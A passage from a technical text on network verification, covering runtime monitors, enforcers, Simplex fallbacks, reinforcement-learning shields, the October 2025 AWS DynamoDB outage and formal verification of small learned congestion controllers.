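He was right about guarantees, and the failures in Alibaba's and Facebook's networks are what his argument would lead one to expect. But an operator doesn't need certainty. A proof establishes that the property P holds if conditions C₁ to Cₙ all hold. P can then fail only if at least one condition fails. If qᵢ is the probability that condition Cᵢ fails, then

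Pr(P fails) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

The probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the conditions are not independent. Suppose the retailer's proof depends on four conditions: B and C run the configurations that the checker read, their software treats filters as the model does, the checker has no bug that affects this result, and nobody changes the filters afterwards. If each condition has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that guests get through is at most 4 in 1,000.

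The proof thus replaces a question about some 280 trillion packets with four questions about equipment and people. That is a gain in knowledge, although the four answers must come from observation, as Fetzer said. But some of these probabilities are unknown, especially for a vendor-specific behaviour that no one has discovered yet.

Some conditions can be observed while the network runs. A program can compare C's configuration with the copy the checker read. After a change, Alibaba's operators compare Hoyan's predictions with the live network within minutes, so they can roll back if the two disagree. A second checker with separately written code can expose some bugs in the first. These checks don't reveal a missing rule, because every condition of the proof about guests may still be true when a cleaner's tablet reaches a payment server.

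## What a runtime monitor can detect

If router C's software differs from the checker's model, a runtime monitor at D can still detect the guest packets that get through. But the monitor can examine only what has happened so far, and the network keeps running.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define what a monitor can conclude from the beginning of a run that may never end. Let u be the finite sequence of events so far and φ the property. The monitor gives one of three answers:

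- "violated" if no continuation of u satisfies φ
- "satisfied" if every continuation of u satisfies φ
- "undecided" in all other cases

Suppose the retailer installs a new router C, which must carry no payment traffic until engineers have loaded its filter. The monitor answers "violated" if a payment packet crosses C before the filter is loaded, and "satisfied" if the filter is loaded first. Nothing that happens later can change either answer. Until one of these events occurs, the answer is "undecided". A monitor without this third answer would have to report "satisfied" or "violated" too early, and either would be misleading.

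Bauer and colleagues write properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Their method turns each formula into a finite state machine. Each event moves the machine to its next state, and each state is labelled with one of the three answers. The monitor stores only its current state, however long the run gets, and gives its verdict at the earliest event that determines it. For a standard collection of specifications, almost all of these machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

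A monitor needs little computation because it checks a single run of the system, whereas a proof has to cover every run the model allows. It also doesn't need a description of how the system works inside, so it can check a controller that nobody knows how to model.

### Three rules for a network

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the rule about the new router, the bad thing is a payment packet crossing C before the filter is in place, and the good thing is the arrival of the filter.

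The difference matters because a monitor has only a finite record. That record can show that a bad thing has happened, but it can't show that a good thing never will, because the good thing could still happen after the record ends. The table applies this to three rules an operator might write.

| Rule | Can a monitor detect a violation? | Can it confirm the rule for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Guests never reach the payment servers | Yes, at the first guest packet | No, a guest packet may come later |
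| The network eventually repairs every fault | No, the repair may still come | No, another fault may follow |
| The network repairs every fault within 50 milliseconds | Yes, once 50 milliseconds pass without a repair | No, another fault may follow |

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule about eventual repair. Whatever the record contains, the network could still repair every open fault and never have another, or it could have a fault that lasts forever. Bauer and colleagues, following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, call a property monitorable while a verdict is still possible, so this rule is never monitorable. Even a fault that has lasted three weeks doesn't violate it, although engineers would call that a failure.

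Adding a deadline solves the problem. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give the example of a NASA experimental drone that must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. Without the time limit, a monitor could never detect a violation by a drone that stayed on the runway. The monitor also needs its own clock to enforce the deadline, because a broken network may stop sending the events that would prompt a check.

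A model of the system can also settle some open cases. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes predictive monitors, which use such a model to reach a verdict with less observation. If the retailer's network has no engineers on duty and its controller stops after three repair attempts, a third failed attempt shows that the repair will never happen. But that verdict depends on the model being accurate, so the monitor loses part of its advantage over a proof.

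A monitorable rule can contain a part whose violation no monitor can detect. "Guests never reach the servers, and the controller sends at least one status report" is monitorable because a guest packet reaching the servers would violate it. But if the status report never comes, the monitor will never raise an alarm about it.

### Hydra checks every packet

The most thorough way to monitor forwarding is to check each packet as it travels. Renganathan, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Hydra*, present a system that does this inside the switches. The operator writes a rule in a small language called Indus. A compiler translates it into P4, a language for programming switches, and the result runs alongside the code that forwards packets. An Indus program has three blocks:

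1. The first switch adds an extra header to the packet and writes the initial checking data into it.
2. Every switch on the way can read and update this data.
3. The last switch evaluates the rule. It lets the packet through, lets it through and sends a report, or rejects it. It also removes the extra header.

For the retailer, A would label each packet "till" or "guest" according to the socket it came in on. B and C would only carry the label. D would look up which label the payment servers' socket requires and reject any packet with the wrong one. The label doesn't depend on the source address, so the check still works if C rewrites addresses.

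Rules about paths use the middle block. In one of Renganathan and colleagues' case studies, the sender of a packet chooses its route, and the operator wants no packet to visit a spine switch (one in the middle of a data centre) more than once. Each spine switch sets a bit in the packet, or marks the packet for rejection if the bit is already set. The whole check needs only two bits. The researchers put a bug in the sender's script on a simulated network of four switches, and Hydra dropped every packet on a forbidden path and let all the permitted ones through.

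The other case study concerns Aether, an open-source platform for private 4G and 5G networks. An operator allows phones to use an application on port 81 and blocks everything else. The fault then develops as follows:

1. Phone 1 connects. The switch stores a shared row that classes port 81 as application 2, and a row that lets phone 1 use application 2.
2. The operator extends the permission to ports 81 and 82 and gives the new rule a higher priority.
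3. Phone 2 connects. The switch gets a new shared row, which classes ports 81 and 82 as application 3, and a row that lets phone 2 use application 3.
4. Phone 1 sends a packet to port 81. The new shared row now classes it as application 3. Phone 1 has no row for application 3, so the switch drops the packet.

The operator only wanted to extend a permission, but phone 1 lost its connection because phone 2 arrived. Hydra's checker keeps its own copy of the operator's rules, so it can report when a switch is about to drop a packet that those rules allow.

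The researchers planted the bug in one case study and describe the bug in the other as already known, so the results don't indicate how many unknown faults Hydra would find in a year of operation. They do show that Hydra can catch a fault caused by the interaction of several table rows that each look correct.

The measured overhead is low. Renganathan and colleagues wrote checkers for 11 properties, each in 14 to 64 lines of Indus. None added a processing stage to the switch program. The most demanding checker raised the use of packet-header memory from 45% to 52%. With all checkers running, the researchers found no statistically significant increase in delay. Throughput stayed at about 20 gigabits per second, far below the switches' capacity, so the test provides little evidence about a fully loaded network.

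Hydra needs programmable switches, at least at the edge. It gives its verdict at the last switch, so a packet that a broken switch loses along the way never gets one. The checker's code is separate from the forwarding code, so the two are unlikely to share a bug. But D's list of labels still comes from the control plane, and a wrong entry in that list would make the check produce wrong results.

Rules that connect several packets are harder to check because the switch has to store information about earlier packets. *Compiling Stateful Network Properties for Runtime Verification* describes Varanus, a 2016 forerunner that put such rules into switches. A switch forwards a packet in microseconds or nanoseconds but takes milliseconds to change a rule. At 10 gigabits per second, more than 800 full-size packets can pass in one millisecond. Hydra avoids this delay for some rules by keeping running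 totals in registers, which the switch updates as each packet passes.

### Samples, gaps and false reports

Where switches can't check every packet, routers can copy a random sample to a monitor. If a router copies each packet with probability s, the chance that none of the n packets in a leak ends up in the sample is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If the router copies 1 packet in 1,000, a leak of 500 packets goes undetected with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Five hundred full-size packets could carry more than 40,000 card numbers. To catch such a leak 95% of the time, the router would have to copy about 1 packet in 167.

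With sampling, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the rule held, but an alarm is as reliable as before, because one guest packet in the sample is enough to break the rule. For the rule about repairs within 50 milliseconds, missing data can also cause false alarms. Losing the message about a fault can hide a violation, while losing the message about the repair makes the monitor report one even if the repair was on time.

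Late messages can cause false alarms. If a repair takes 40 milliseconds but the message reporting it takes 70, the repair may appear to have missed its deadline. The monitor can wait for late messages and compare their timestamps, but this also delays real alarms and requires the routers' clocks to agree to within a few milliseconds.

A monitor can handle a gap by calculating what probably happened in it. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover drives itself, 90% of the messages are pings that change nothing, 5% order maximum speed, 3% order a stop and 2% order low speed. If one message goes missing, the monitor keeps all four possibilities with these probabilities. If the next message is "keep", which Earth never sends to a rover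 that is driving itself, the monitor can rule out that the missing message was a ping, even though that had seemed 90% likely. The retailer could treat a lost status message from C in the same way, but only if it had reliable figures for how often C changes its state.

False telemetry is worse than missing telemetry because nothing marks it as doubtful. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a router's operating system that sent some messages twice. One of the two copies, at random, reported zero received packets. The control software classified working connections as faulty and removed them from its map, which caused unnecessary congestion elsewhere.

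### Monitoring assumptions

If a proof assumes that at most one link is broken, a monitor can count broken links and alert the operator when the proof no longer applies. Many assumptions are easy to monitor because they are safety properties that depend on only a few values. Aviation has a similar practice. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a drone that crashes once every thousand hours. The drone is unsafe in general, but it may still be flown safely if it stays over unpopulated areas, and a monitor can check its position during flight.

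It is much harder to monitor the assumption that the controller has a correct picture of the network. A controller that plans routes for a large network needs two inputs, the topology (which links exist and how much they can carry) and the demand (how much traffic there is to send from each entry point to each exit). Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, studied the reports on all major outages in a large cloud provider's network from 2019 to 2024. Wrong inputs to the controller were the most common root cause, accounting for more than a third of the outages.

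In one outage, an updated program assembled its map before all the routers had responded, so the map lacked about a third of the network's capacity. The controller found the best possible routes for that map, but they couldn't carry all the traffic, and the network became congested. Existing checks correctly confirmed that neither the map nor any region of it was empty. A proof of the controller's algorithm would not have helped, because the algorithm worked correctly.

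CrossCheck, the system that Krentsel and colleagues built, compares the controller's inputs with measurements from the routers. It uses the fact that the same traffic shows up in several places:

- The bytes that leave one end of a link should match the bytes that arrive at the other.
- The traffic that enters a router should match the traffic that leaves it.
- The load that the demand figures predict for a link should match the load that the routers count there.

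In a real network, these equalities hold only roughly. The loads counted at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% on 95% of links. Predicted and counted loads agreed within 5.6% on only 75% of links, mainly because routes sometimes changed during the measurement.

CrossCheck corrects faulty counters by a vote before it judges the inputs. Suppose a router receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic and sends 50 and 70 units over all its outgoing links except one. The remaining link must carry 80 units, even if its counter shows zero. Each link has up to five estimates of its traffic: the counters at its two ends, the prediction from the demand figures, and a calculation like this one for each of the two routers it connects. CrossCheck groups the estimates that roughly agree and picks the group with the most weight. It settles the link with the clearest result first, then uses that value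 to help settle the others.

A faulty counter causes mismatches between predicted and counted traffic on only a few neighbouring links, while wrong demand figures cause them on every link along the affected routes. CrossCheck therefore calculates the share of links on which the prediction and the corrected count agree within 5.6%. It raises an alarm when that share falls to 71.4% or lower, which is just below the lowest share seen in two weeks of normal operation. To check the topology, it takes a majority vote among five signals for each link, including whether traffic is flowing.

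This method works better in larger networks. If each of n links agrees with probability p when the inputs are correct, independently of the others, and the limit is Γ, then the false-alarm rate of a single check is at most

e^(−nD), where D = Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.75 and Γ = 0.714, D is about 0.0034. The bound is 72% for 100 links, 3.5% for 1,000 and about 1 in 23,000 for 3,000. But a change of route affects many links at once, so they aren't independent and the true rate can exceed the bound.

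Low false-alarm rates matter because the controller runs every few minutes. With a check every five minutes, a rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop looking at them. The main results are as follows:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Live network, four weeks | No false alarms, and the one known wrong input detected |
| Simulation with 2–3% of the demand missing | Detected in 74% of cases |
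| Simulation with 5% or more missing | Detected in all cases |
| Simulation with up to 30% of counters set to zero | No false alarms |
| Simulation with more than 4% of routers reporting no forwarding entries | False alarms begin |

In the live test, a new software release made a database double all its demand figures for most of three days. CrossCheck's score fell steeply. The existing checks missed the error, and staff eventually found it by hand. The database was a copy that supplied capacity planning, so the controller never received the wrong figures. CrossCheck was running only as an observer, with no connection to the controller.

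By the 3/p rule, a four-week test without a false alarm rules out only false-alarm rates above about one every nine days, at 95% confidence. One detection in one incident rules out only detection rates below 5%. The evidence for high detection rates therefore comes almost entirely from the simulations, in which the researchers chose the errors. Errors that raise some demand figures and lower others were harder to detect, especially in very small networks, where the increases and decreases can cancel out on shared links.

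### When no alarm comes

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that nothing went wrong when the monitor was more likely to detect a problem. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that 500 guest packets reached the servers last night. If the monitor samples 1 packet in 1,000 and raises no alarm, the chance is still 6.3%. If it samples 1 in 100, the chance falls to 0.07%. A monitor that checks every packet at D brings the chance close to zero, if the monitor is working. A crashed monitor raises no alarm either, so the retailer should regularly send a harmless test packet from the guest Wi-Fi to a payment server and check that the alarm goes off.

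Even then, the absence of alarms is evidence only about the situations that occurred. If C has no filter, a perfect monitor at D can go months without raising an alarm, until the cable between A and B breaks. A proof attempt that allows for one broken link reveals the missing filter before that happens. In this respect a proof is much stronger evidence, because it covers packets that nobody has sent and failures that haven't happened yet.

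By contrast, a monitor can detect the effects of a memory error in C. If the error corrupts the filter in the running router, the configuration file is still correct and the proof still passes, but the monitor detects the first guest packet that gets through. Renganathan and colleagues point out that even a simple test packet can reveal such a fault when a checker that relies on a model can't. A monitor needs only a rule that the failure breaks, not a theory of how the router might fail. If the rule covers guests but not the cleaning company's tablets, the monitor won't check the tablets, just as the proof didn't.

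## Blocking and reversing unsafe actions

To protect the payment servers, D has to drop the guest packets, as the last switch does in Hydra, because a monitor that only raises alarms doesn't stop them. An operator can also act earlier by putting an enforcer between the controller and the routers. The enforcer checks each configuration command before it reaches a router and either passes it on or blocks it.

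### What stopping a system can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined enforcers that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Such an enforcer can't see future steps, so it can't allow a bad sequence in the hope that later steps will correct it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so there must be a definite point at which the run goes wrong.

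Suppose the retailer's controller must not prefer the route through C until C has its guest filter. The enforcer needs only two states. It starts in "no filter", where it stops the controller if its next command would make the route through C preferred. The command that loads the filter moves the enforcer to "filter loaded", where it lets the controller prefer that route.

However, stopping the controller can't enforce every safety property. A monitor can detect that the network took more than 50 milliseconds to repair a fault, but an enforcer can't prevent this delay by stopping the controller, because time keeps passing. Stopping the controller may even guarantee that the repair is late. Schneider points out that a limit counted in steps is enforceable, because a stopped system takes no more steps. An enforcer could therefore limit the controller to three other commands before it repairs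 a fault, but if it stops the controller after the third, the fault remains.

The enforcer must also monitor every action that affects safety, and the controller must not be able to alter the enforcer. An enforcer that monitors only the controller's commands will not detect an engineer deleting C's filter by hand.

An operator who can't express a rule exactly can enforce a stricter one, which guarantees that the original is also followed. But the stricter rule blocks some harmless commands. In the extreme case, an enforcer that refuses every command prevents the controller from doing any useful work as well as from making mistakes.

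### Holding commands back

The controller might replace C's filter with a newer version by sending two commands, "delete the old filter" and "add the new filter". C would have no filter between the two commands. An enforcer that can only stop the controller has to stop it at the first command, even though the two together are harmless.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcers that can also suppress commands and insert others. Such an enforcer would hold back the deletion, report to the controller that it had worked, and send both commands to C when the second arrived. This resembles a database transaction, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. C also has to apply both commands in one step, as many routers can, or it will still briefly have no filter.

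Ligatti and colleagues ask two things of an enforcer. Whatever it lets through must obey the rule, and it must leave runs that already obey the rule unchanged. With the power to suppress and insert, an enforcer can meet both requirements for a larger class of rules, which they call renewal properties. A rule belongs to this class if, for every endless run σ,

σ obeys the rule ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ obey the rule

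The class contains every safety property and some rules that require something good to happen eventually. One such rule is that a system that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The enforcer holds back every action until the audit occurs, then releases them all.

Some reasonable rules still fall outside the class. Suppose a rule requires the controller to eventually return every router it takes out of service for an upgrade. A controller that always takes out the next router before returning the last one obeys this rule, but some router is always out of service. An enforcer that holds commands until all the routers are back will therefore never release any.

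The method has a more serious limitation for autonomous networks. Ligatti and colleagues note that an enforcer can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and the same problem arises in a closed control loop. If the enforcer holds back a new link cost, the network delay doesn't change, and the retailer's controller wrongly treats the new cost as ineffective. The enforcer can therefore group commands only until the controller takes its next measurement.

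### A simple controller in reserve

For some controllers, nobody can write a rule that separates correct commands from incorrect ones. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, requires only that the system can still recover after each command.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program first and let it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

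A control system uses a complex controller for performance and keeps a simple, verified one in reserve. Before each command, a decision program checks whether the simple controller could still recover the system afterwards. It rejects the command if recovery is in doubt and otherwise allows it, even if it may not be the best one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a normal flight controller and a much simpler secondary one that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

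The simple controller has to take over before the system reaches its safety limit. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares waiting until the limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. The switch has to happen while the system is still inside a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can keep it within all its limits and bring it back to its target. For some physical systems, engineers can calculate this region as an ellipsoid that the system never leaves once the simple controller takes over.

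The same reasoning applies to a network, although it has no such simple geometry. Suppose a core router can hold a million routes, a deleted filter lets in 50,000 more per second, and the fallback needs four seconds to restore the filter. Another 200,000 routes will arrive in that time, so the fallback must take over at 800,000 routes at the latest, or at 700,000 if the decision program reads the count only every two seconds.

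### Removing unsafe choices in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calculate in advance which actions are safe in each situation. They developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, but it works for other controllers too. It treats control as a game between the system and its environment:

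1. Engineers write down the safety rule and a simplified model of what the environment can do.
2. A program computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
3. While the system runs, a shield allows only actions that lead to another state in W.

If g is the current state, l is the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows action a, the allowed actions are

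{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres per second can flow in, and there may be no outflow. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve can close.

In the retailer's network, B and C both have the guest filter, and all traffic goes through B. Suppose the controller wants to delete C's filter to free some memory. A check of the current forwarding tables would allow this. But the environment's next move could be to cut the cable between A and B, which would let guests through C before the controller could react. The state after the deletion is therefore outside W, so the shield forbids the deletion.

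Engineers can place the shield before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. In the second arrangement, the controller can output a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could make that action lead to a violation.

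The guarantee depends on that model. If the retailer's engineers leave out broken cables, the shield will allow the deletion. When the environment does something outside the model, the method counts this as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer holds from then on.

### A fallback that the operator can still reach

Simplex and shielding both need a known safe fallback that remains reachable. In Simplex, the fallback is the simple controller. A shield needs at least one safe action in every state, and it always has one if the system starts inside W and the environment behaves as modeled.

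Doing nothing isn't always safe in a network, since links break and traffic grows without any command. The retailer's fallback could be a fixed set of link weights and filters that engineers have proved safe for any single link failure. But a configuration saved last month may lack the address range of a shop that opened last week, so the engineers have to recheck the fallback after each change to the network.

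Operators also have to be able to activate the fallback. Sha requires that faults in the complex part of a system can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs in time. At Rogers and Facebook, engineers relied on the failed network for access to the equipment they needed to repair it.

One solution is to store the fallback on the router. Some routers accept a change on trial and restore the old configuration after, say, five minutes unless the controller confirms the new one. If the change cuts the router's connection to the controller, no confirmation arrives and the router reverts. This works only if the router is still running, and the core routers at Rogers were not.

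### Rollout in stages and rollback

Rollback reverses an unsafe change only after it has taken effect, so the damage grows with the delay. Suppose a change opens a leak of 1 gigabit per second. The monitor detects it after 30 seconds, and the controller closes it 10 seconds later. By then, 40 gigabits (5 gigabytes) have leaked, which could hold about 300 million card numbers in plain text. Even if the monitor detected the leak within one second, almost 1.4 gigabytes would get out before the controller closed it.

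A staged rollout limits how many customers a bad change can affect. A retailer with 200 shops might change two of them, wait ten minutes and then continue. A fault that appears within those ten minutes and stays local affects 1% of the shops. But the wait would not reveal a memory fault that takes an hour to develop, and a two-shop trial would not reveal that a link can carry the diverted traffic of two shops but not of 200. A staged rollout also fails if the fault spreads, as at Rogers, where changing the first distribution router was enough to flood the core.

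Rollback leaves some harm in place:

| Harm | Effect of restoring the old configuration | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Guests have copied card numbers | Stops further copying | Banks have to replace the cards |
| Customers couldn't call 911 | Lets later calls through | Nothing can make up for the missed calls |
| Other systems have changed their own records during the fault | Removes the cause | Each of those systems needs its own recovery |
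| The change has cut the management connection | None, because the command can't reach the router | A timer on the router, a separate connection or a site visit |

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, new connections to DynamoDB, a cloud database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), began failing in the Northern Virginia region, and many services that depend on DynamoDB failed too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that manages DynamoDB's DNS records.

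The automation has two components. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, and regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to them. The Enactors put the plans into effect. Three of them run independently in separate locations, so that the others can continue if one fails. The outage developed as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in use. It was. The Enactor then ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several updates.
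2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newest plans to all endpoints (the names at which customers reach the service) and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The first Enactor reached the region's main endpoint and replaced the newer plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was no longer true.
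5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in use. This removed every address for the endpoint.
6. With the active plan gone, the records were inconsistent, and no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair them by hand.

New connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m., but they also had to repair some internal tools. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m.

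The effects lasted long after DynamoDB recovered. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it through regular checks, which depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, leases gradually expired, and AWS couldn't start new virtual machines on servers without one. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that new ones expired before it had finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and launches of virtual machines had fully recovered by 1:50 p.m., about 14 hours after the outage began.

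This is AWS's own account, and outsiders can't check the internal records, but it is specific and unflattering. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Nothing in the account suggests that the old plan was faulty when the Planner wrote it. A proof that each new plan directed traffic correctly would therefore not have prevented the outage.

### The interval between check and action

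The first Enactor's check was correct when it was made, but the system had changed by the time the Enactor acted. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the action in one indivisible step. An Enactor would write plan 7 only if the active plan's number was still below 7 at that instant. The clean-up would likewise delete a plan only if it wasn't in use.

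The same fault can affect any check of a network change. If other changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that at least one arrives during an interval of t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

Hoyan needs about ten minutes to simulate Alibaba's network. If a check takes that long and other changes arrive at random, averaging six per hour, the probability that at least one arrives during the check is 63%. With VeriFlow's average check time of 0.38 milliseconds, it is less than one in a million. But a fast check helps only if the action follows immediately, and AWS's problem was the delay between the check and the action.

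An enforcer can record the version of everything the check read and refuse the change if any of it has since been modified. If the check takes ten minutes and that data is modified six times an hour on average, a change would need an average of 2.7 attempts to get through. The enforcer could instead make other controllers wait during the check, but a cable could still break in that time, so the check should also cover single link failures.

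### The cost of a wrong block

When harmful commands are rare, most of the commands that an accurate enforcer blocks can be harmless. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, and the enforcer blocks 99% of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten out of eleven blocks are mistakes.

When the network is working normally, a wrong block delays an engineer by a few minutes, but during an outage it can prevent the repair. If the cable between A and B breaks and the enforcer has an outdated record in which C lacks its filter, it may block the controller from moving traffic to C, and the tills can't take card payments until someone overrides the block.

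The AWS outage included a real case of this kind. AWS's load balancers have a health-check system that takes faulty equipment out of service. During the recovery, this system started using new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra work delayed further checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy equipment returned to service. AWS says it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in such a failover.

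Another safeguard blocked customers who wanted to report problems. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, and the Support Center locked out legitimate users.

Whether to block a doubtful command depends on the cost of both possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the command is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful command through and R the cost of refusing a harmless one, blocking is better when

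pH > (1 − p)R

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of causing a leak that would cost the retailer $1 million, so allowing it has an expected cost of $10,000. The enforcer should block the command if refusing a harmless one costs $5,000, but allow it if the tills are down and refusal costs $50,000. The operator has to estimate these costs before an outage, because there will be no time to do so during one.

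### Several controllers at once

Large networks need more than one controller. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), Sifakis, Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, expect many agents to pursue their own goals while coordinating on shared ones. They consider this one reason autonomous networks are harder to build than autonomous cars.

Separate enforcers don't solve the problem. Schneider showed that several enforcers acting together enforce all their rules at once. But the combined rules may leave no useful action. After a fault, one enforcer may refuse the route through B because it is overloaded, while another refuses the route through C because it has no filter. Each would accept the route the other refuses, so the tills get neither. Engineers using shields can avoid this by computing a single shield from all the rules, if the combined calculation is still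 manageable.

Two approved changes can also be unsafe together. Suppose one controller wants to delete C's filter because guests currently use only B, and another wants to move guests to C because C has a filter. Both checks read the same network state and pass, both controllers act, and guests end up on C without a filter. Comparing versions of only the items being changed wouldn't reveal the conflict, because one controller changes a filter and the other changes a route. The comparison has to include everything each check relied on.

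Controllers may also undo each other's changes. A controller that reduces delay may spread traffic over B and C, while one that saves energy moves it all to B so that it can switch C off. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) want an autonomous agent to select goals that are compatible in its current situation. When the controllers are separate, the operator has to set priorities between them. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a whole system of interacting agents, but these methods give much weaker evidence than a proof about one rule.

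The safest arrangement is a single queue in which an enforcer checks and applies one change at a time. But if the queue fails, no controller can make a repair. AWS ran three independent Enactors to avoid depending on one, and the outage began when the work of two overlapped.

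## Networks run by learned controllers

An enforcer can keep guests away from the payment servers because someone can write that rule down, but other decisions have no such rule. Suppose the retailer copies its sales records to the data centre all day, over the links that the tills use. If the copying program sends too fast, queues build up in the routers and the tills miss their 50-millisecond target, but if it sends too slowly, the records arrive late. The right rate depends on what everyone else is sending at that moment.

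Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make such choices. This method adjusts a neural network's numerical weights so that actions with a high reward become more likely. For example, the learned controller Aurora sets the sending rate of a data transfer, Pensieve picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video, and CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users.

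Nobody wrote the rule that a learned controller follows, and a reviewer can't work it out by reading the weights. Each decision also affects the measurements used to make the next one. Keeping the same sending rate for one step while packets are being lost does little harm, but keeping it for a thousand steps can ruin the connection for everyone sharing it. Evidence for trusting the controller therefore has to cover sequences of decisions.

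### A controller with two neurons

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the most common design, called ReLU, it outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Suppose the retailer's controller measures queueing delay d and packet loss l, both on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst the link has shown), and has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − 2d)

h₂ = max(0, d + l − 0.4)

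y = h₁ − 2h₂

The program speeds up if y is positive and slows down if y is negative. The retailer never wants it to speed up when l is 0.5 or more. As with Minesweeper, the solver looks for a violation, which here is any input with l ≥ 0.5 and y > 0.

Everything except the two max functions is linear. Each neuron is either on, with a positive sum, or off, with an output of zero. That makes four cases, and each contains only linear conditions:

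| h₁ | h₂ | Output y | Can y be positive when l ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (d < 0.5) | On | 1.8 − 4d − 2l | Yes, for example at d = 0.1 and l = 0.6, where y = 0.2 |
| Off (d ≥ 0.5) | On | 0.8 − 2d − 2l | No, y is at most −1.2 |
| On | Off | 1 − 2d | This case can't occur, because h₂ is off only if d + l ≤ 0.4 |
| Off | Off | 0 | This case can't occur, for the same reason |

The counterexample has high packet loss and little delay, which happens on links whose routers have little memory for queues and drop packets before a delay builds up. A controller trained only on links with long queues may have had no such case in its training data.

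Suppose further training raises the weight of h₂ from 2 to 10. When l ≥ 0.5, h₂ is at least d + 0.1, so in the first case y is at most 1 − 2d − 10(d + 0.1) = −12d, which is never positive. In the second case y is negative. The solver finds no violation in any case, which proves the rule for every delay and loss on the scale.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 280 trillion for Aurora's 48 neurons. Solvers skip most of them by working out early which neurons can't change state, such as h₂ here, but no known method is fast on every network. Verification is easier because engineers give these controllers a few meaningful measurements, so the networks can stay small.

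### Several decisions in a row

*Verifying deep-rl-driven systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) proposed formal verification for learned controllers of this kind, including ones for congestion control and video streaming. Three of its four authors then worked on whiRL, a tool that *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) tested in more detail.

To check k decisions in a row, whiRL gives the solver k copies of the neural network and searches for inputs x₁ to x_k that satisfy

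I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(x_k))

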